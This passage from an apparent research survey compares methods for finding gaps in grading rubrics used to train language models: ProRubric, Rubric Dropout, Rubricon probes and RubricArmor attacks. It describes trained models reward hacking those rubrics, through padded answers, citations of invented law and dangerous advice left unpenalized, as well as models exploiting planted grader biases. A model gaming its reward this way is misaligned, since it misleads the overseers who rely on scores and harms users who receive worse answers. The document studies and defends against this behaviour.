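Shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference, but combining the same criteria in another way recovered about a third of the loss. For example, the tenant rubric's deadline, written demand and court criteria could form one group that earns its 11 points only if all three are met, with the photographs scored separately. A response that misses only the deadline would then score 1/12 (0.08) instead of the 7/12 (0.58) it gets under the weighted sum, because the other two steps could no longer make up for the missing deadline.

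But grouping doesn't penalize invented law. The original response meets all three criteria in the group, so it still scores 11/12. The researchers acknowledge that grouping affects only what the criteria cover, so ProRubric gives each group a failure clause, which describes something that cancels the group's credit. "Fails if it cites law that does not exist" would reduce the tenant response's score to zero. A failure clause is in effect a new absence criterion that the model can't offset within the group, so it improves coverage as well as changing how the criteria add up.

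The table gives only weak evidence about the failure clauses, because removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The edits to the untrained model's answers, described earlier, isolate their effect better. Adding a needless high-risk test barely changed the reward under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 1.4 points with groups and by 5.8 with ProRubric.

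*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore mainly addresses how criteria are added up. It shows that this matters in medicine, but not that missing criteria are harmless. Even with ProRubric, the score on the physicians' criteria stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers attribute this to ProRubric still adding up the groups, so that extra material still raises the score. But that happens only if nothing in the rubric penalizes the extra material. The version with one overall score is also ambiguous, because a grader that reads the whole list and gives a single score can deduct points for something the list doesn't mention. In science, the changes that kept the criteria separate or word for word recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, which suggests that the content of the criteria matters there too.

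The study also shows how unreliable rubric-free model judges can be. When comparing answers from the trained and untrained models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical pairs and 1% of science pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94% and 90%. Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges agreed much more closely, each preferring the untrained model on 68% to 73% of medical prompts, but all three had the same instructions about brevity and accuracy.

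*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves each rubric's criteria unchanged but removes a random share of them from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric in that step, so their scores remain comparable. The aim is to keep the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, because that criterion won't count at every step.

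They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade responses to two benchmarks. For the largest model on difficult HealthBench prompts, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The table shows the average score Sonnet gave over steps 400 to 600.

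| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping 60% of the criteria left the medical score half a point lower than using no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping each one independently. The researchers ran each condition once, and the gains partly depend on when training stops. In medicine, the best checkpoint scored about the same with and without dropout. A developer who stopped near the peak would have done better than dropout did later, but finding the peak requires the more expensive grader.

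The researchers' analysis shows why dropout can't make up for a missing criterion. Let *δ* be how far a response's verdict on a criterion is above the average for responses to the same prompt. The response's lead in weighted points, *u*, is the sum of *wδ* over all criteria. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = (1-f)\,u \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_{\text{dropout}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

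On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead by the same factor, so a response still gains nothing for avoiding a flaw that no criterion mentions. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest when a lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two responses both lead by 3 points. One gets its lead from a single criterion with a weight of 6, the other from six criteria with a weight of 1 each, and *δ* is 0.5 for every criterion. Dropping half of the criteria gives the first lead a standard deviation of 1.5 and the second 0.6, so training favours the second response more consistently.

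Rubric Dropout addresses how criteria count during training, not which criteria are missing. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet measures grader error rather than missing criteria, because both models graded the same criteria. Grader error can also grow as training continues.

### Probing a rubric without training

Probing a rubric for what it misses takes less compute than training a model on it, because probing only asks a model for responses that meet every criterion. A reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric then lists what is wrong with or missing from each response, and the findings become new criteria. In the tenant example, a probe response could give the deadline, the written demand, the court and the photographs, score 12/12, and still cite invented law. The reviewer would object to the invented law, and the rubric writer would add a criterion against citing it.

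Prompting an untrained model with the rubric can produce far higher rubric scores than training did. Mahmoud and colleagues put each rubric into the untrained model's instructions and had the three reference models grade the responses, with credit only for criteria that all three accepted. The responses scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. In the runs with the weak grader, the trained models didn't see the rubric when answering, and they never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

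Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI use two kinds of probe in Rubricon. In a negative probe, GPT-5.1 writes a deliberately poor response whose defects the current rubric may overlook. In a completeness probe, it tries to satisfy every criterion. In both cases, a separate reviewer sees only the task and the response, and another model call turns the reviewer's relevant findings into new criteria if the rubric doesn't already cover them. The negative probe mainly looks for errors. The completeness probe looks for omissions, so it tends to add criteria that require something to be present, and a rubric with too many of those can encourage long answers.

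Before the two probes, Rubricon takes the best of five draft rubrics, then adds useful criteria from the other four and any missing requirements from the prompt. After the probes, it removes criteria that seem misleading or too easy to meet. To test the result after each stage, the researchers scored eight models' responses to each task with the generated rubric and with an expert-written one, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table averages the results over four benchmarks.

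| After this stage | Agreement with expert rubrics (ρ) | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Missing requirements from the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Negative probe | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probe | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removal of poor criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Adding requirements from the prompt made no difference, probably because the drafts already covered most of them. The negative probe had the largest effect of any single stage. More than half of its average gain came from PRBench, the law and finance benchmark, where ρ rose from 0.417 to 0.471.

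Each row includes all the stages above it, so the table doesn't show the effect of removing one stage and keeping the rest, as an ablation would. The completeness probe may have added little because the negative probe had already found the important gaps. In a second round of additions and removals, ρ fell to 0.400 after the additions and rose to 0.428 after the removals. Some of the added criteria were harmful, and without an ablation we can't tell how much the good ones contributed.

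Agreement with expert rubrics is also an indirect measure of coverage. If the experts' rubrics omit a flaw, adding it to a generated rubric doesn't improve agreement. A criterion for a flaw that none of the eight responses contains doesn't affect the ranking, although it could matter a lot once a model trains on the rubric.

The removal stage may undo some of the coverage that matters for training. Rubricon drops a criterion if an evasive or weak response could satisfy it. In the paper's example, a user asks what to do for a friend with severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. The stage removed criteria that required the response not to present over-the-counter medicine as adequate treatment and not to give advice that could increase the risk. An evasive answer meets both, and because Rubricon gives every criterion a positive weight, the answer would earn points for saying nothing harmful.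 Removing such criteria brought the ranking in this example much closer to the experts' (ρ rose from 0.420 to 0.925), but it also removed penalties for dangerous advice, which a model could start giving during training. Negative weights would avoid this conflict, since an evasive answer would earn no points for avoiding a penalty.

Tkachenko and colleagues also used Rubricon's rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. On 500 other prompts, graded with the physicians' criteria, the model scored 0.739, compared with 0.708 for a model trained on rubrics from the strongest competing method (95% interval for the difference, 0.021 to 0.043). The gain is encouraging, but we can't attribute it to the probes because the experiment tested the whole system. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward what a response includes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong grader, a similar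 HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while the rubric-free judges came to slightly prefer the untrained model.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a method around a stricter version of the negative probe, which they call an attack. An attacker model writes a response and names a defect in it. The attack succeeds only if the grader gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect exists and substantially reduces quality. For example, if a rubric checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France, a response that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks.

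Another model then repairs the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the new version only if the attacking response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model judges that the valid criteria are intact. The next attack targets the repaired rubric. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several consecutive rounds produce no accepted change.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and counted how often the better response scored higher.

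| Rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Repaired from the attacker's descriptions of defects, with no response written | 71.7% |
| Repaired from responses that meet the rubric but have no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The second row shows that it isn't enough to ask a model what its rubric lacks. On two of the nine sets, repairs made this way left the rubrics worse than the originals, perhaps because they penalized valid responses for unconfirmed defects. Writing a response gives the repair step something concrete to check. The version in the third row omits both the deliberate defect and the judge that confirms it, so the test doesn't show which one matters more.

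Accuracy rose quickly over the first rounds and then levelled off, while the number of criteria hardly changed. On one benchmark, the count went from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric, so the repairs mostly reworded criteria instead of adding them. An auditor who judged coverage by the number of criteria would miss most of the improvement.

Models trained on RubricArmor's rubrics also generally did better than models trained on rubrics from four other methods. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 prompts, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor led on 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best competing rubrics gave a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor was ahead after a correction for length (33.6% against 31.9%). That is consistent with better protection against padding, though the researchers didn't measure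 reward hacking directly.

In probing, as in flaw-listing audits, the reviewer may overlook the same things as the rubric's writer. The risk is greater in probing because the reviewers are language models. In most of RubricArmor's experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubric, attacked it, confirmed the defects, repaired the criteria and reviewed the repairs. If the model treats a nonexistent housing law as real, it won't write a criterion against citing that law or confirm the citation as a defect. When attacks stop succeeding, we know only that this attacker found no further defect that this judge confirmed. The rubric may still have gaps that one or both of them can't detect. The grader in these experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, which provides some independence, but only in deciding whether a response meets the criteria.

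Rubricon's reviewer is in one respect more independent than RubricArmor's judge, because it lists defects without being told what the writer of the response intended, while the judge only checks the defect that the attacker names. Using a reviewer from a different model family would help further, though models may learn similar mistakes from similar training data.

The best way to check the model reviewer is to have experts read some of the probe responses. Suppose they list 60 flaws in 20 responses, and the model reviewer listed 36 of them. The reviewer then misses about 40% of the flaws that experts see, and the auditor can check whether the missed flaws are of a particular kind. Reading 20 responses takes one expert about 6 hours at the 18 minutes per response assumed earlier.

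### Comparing ordinary, probe and trained responses

An auditor can measure the same rubric on three kinds of response, and its coverage rates will differ a lot. Suppose experts read one response of each kind to each of the same 40 prompts. The ordinary responses come from the earlier audit and have 180 flaws. The figures for the other two kinds are invented for illustration.

| | Ordinary responses | Probe responses | Responses after training |
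|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws listed | 180 | 120 | 160 |
| Flaws that no criterion penalizes | 63 | 112 | 112 |
| Uncaught share | 35% | 93% | 70% |
| Uncaught flaws per response | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Different kinds of uncaught flaw | 9 | 16 | 14 |

You can learn almost nothing about a rubric from the uncaught share for probe responses. A probe response has full marks, so any flaws left in it are ones that no criterion penalizes or that the grader missed. The share will be close to 100% whether the rubric is good or bad, and reporting on this basis that a rubric "misses 93% of flaws" would mislead readers. A more useful figure is the number of prompts for which the probe produced a full-mark response with a severe flaw. If it did so on 28 of 40 prompts before the repairs and 10 after, the rubrics have become harder to exploit, at least for the same attacker with the same number of attempts.

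The rate after training is also hard to compare with the rate for ordinary responses, since the uncaught share of flaws can rise even when responses only improve. In this example, responses did get worse in one way, with uncaught flaws rising from 1.6 to 2.8 per response. Only the rate for ordinary responses describes how well the rubric covers the model's current flaws.

Probe responses are more useful for predicting which flaws will appear during training, and the last row of the table can be used to test this. Suppose the trained model's responses show 14 kinds of uncaught flaw, of which the ordinary audit had already found 6, the probes 9, and the two together 10. The probes then predicted more kinds than the ordinary audit did, but 4 kinds appeared only after training. Neither the Rubricon nor the RubricArmor experiments seem to include this comparison. Both studies show that rubrics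 improve after probing, which is indirect evidence that the probes find flaws that matter.

Probes and training will probably find different flaws. A model told to write badly may produce flaws that training would never favour, such as putting Paris in Asia. Training can also gradually make responses four times as long, a flaw that a single probe response might not show.

This is also why one audit before training isn't enough. Even if the rubric stays the same, the responses being graded keep changing. Mahmoud and colleagues say a fixed rubric is liable to miss failures that emerge as the model adapts to it. An audit of their untrained medical model would have covered responses of about 2,100 characters, but the trained model's responses were almost three times as long.

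The changes can also come early in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its medical models and scored them on the physicians' shared criteria during the 300-step runs. With the weighted sum, the score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. More than 60% of the decline came in those first 50 steps, so an audit halfway through would have been too late to prevent most of the harm. With ProRubric, the score was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3, so a good result at that point would have been misleading.

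It probably makes more sense to audit coverage whenever the average rubric score has risen by a set amount, such as 0.05, than after a set number of training steps. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader. Models began to exploit them anywhere between step 68 and step 478, and in two of eight settings they didn't do so at all. Those were grader errors, but gaps in a rubric may take just as varied a time to matter. The auditor should also check after adding criteria, because a new criterion changes which responses score well and may move the model toward a flaw it had no reason to produce before. For example, a penalty for padding could lead it to omit warnings that no criterion requires.

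An audit with two experts and 40 responses takes about 24 hours of expert time, so five audits during a training run would take 120 hours. To save time, the auditor could run fewer audits and use blind preference tests between them. At JudgmentBench's median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, two experts could compare the current model with the previous version on 40 prompts in about two and a half hours of combined time. If the rubric score has risen but the experts don't prefer the newer responses, the auditor can run a full audit. However, the test may fail when it is most needed, because the lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer responses and these rubrics encourage length. The experts may therefore prefer the newer responses just because they are longer. The auditor could reduce this problem by also counting unrequested material or by having experts judge responses of similar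 length.

Audits from different points in training should use the same prompts, none of which the model has trained on, so that differences between audits come from the model and not the prompts. Experts may become stricter or more lenient over several weeks. To detect this, the auditor can mix a few of the untrained model's responses into every batch without telling the experts which they are. If the experts list 4.5 flaws per response for the untrained model in the first batch and 6 in the third, part of any increase for the trained model comes from the experts. The experts shouldn't see the lists from earlier audits until they finish their own, for the same reason they shouldn't see the rubric.
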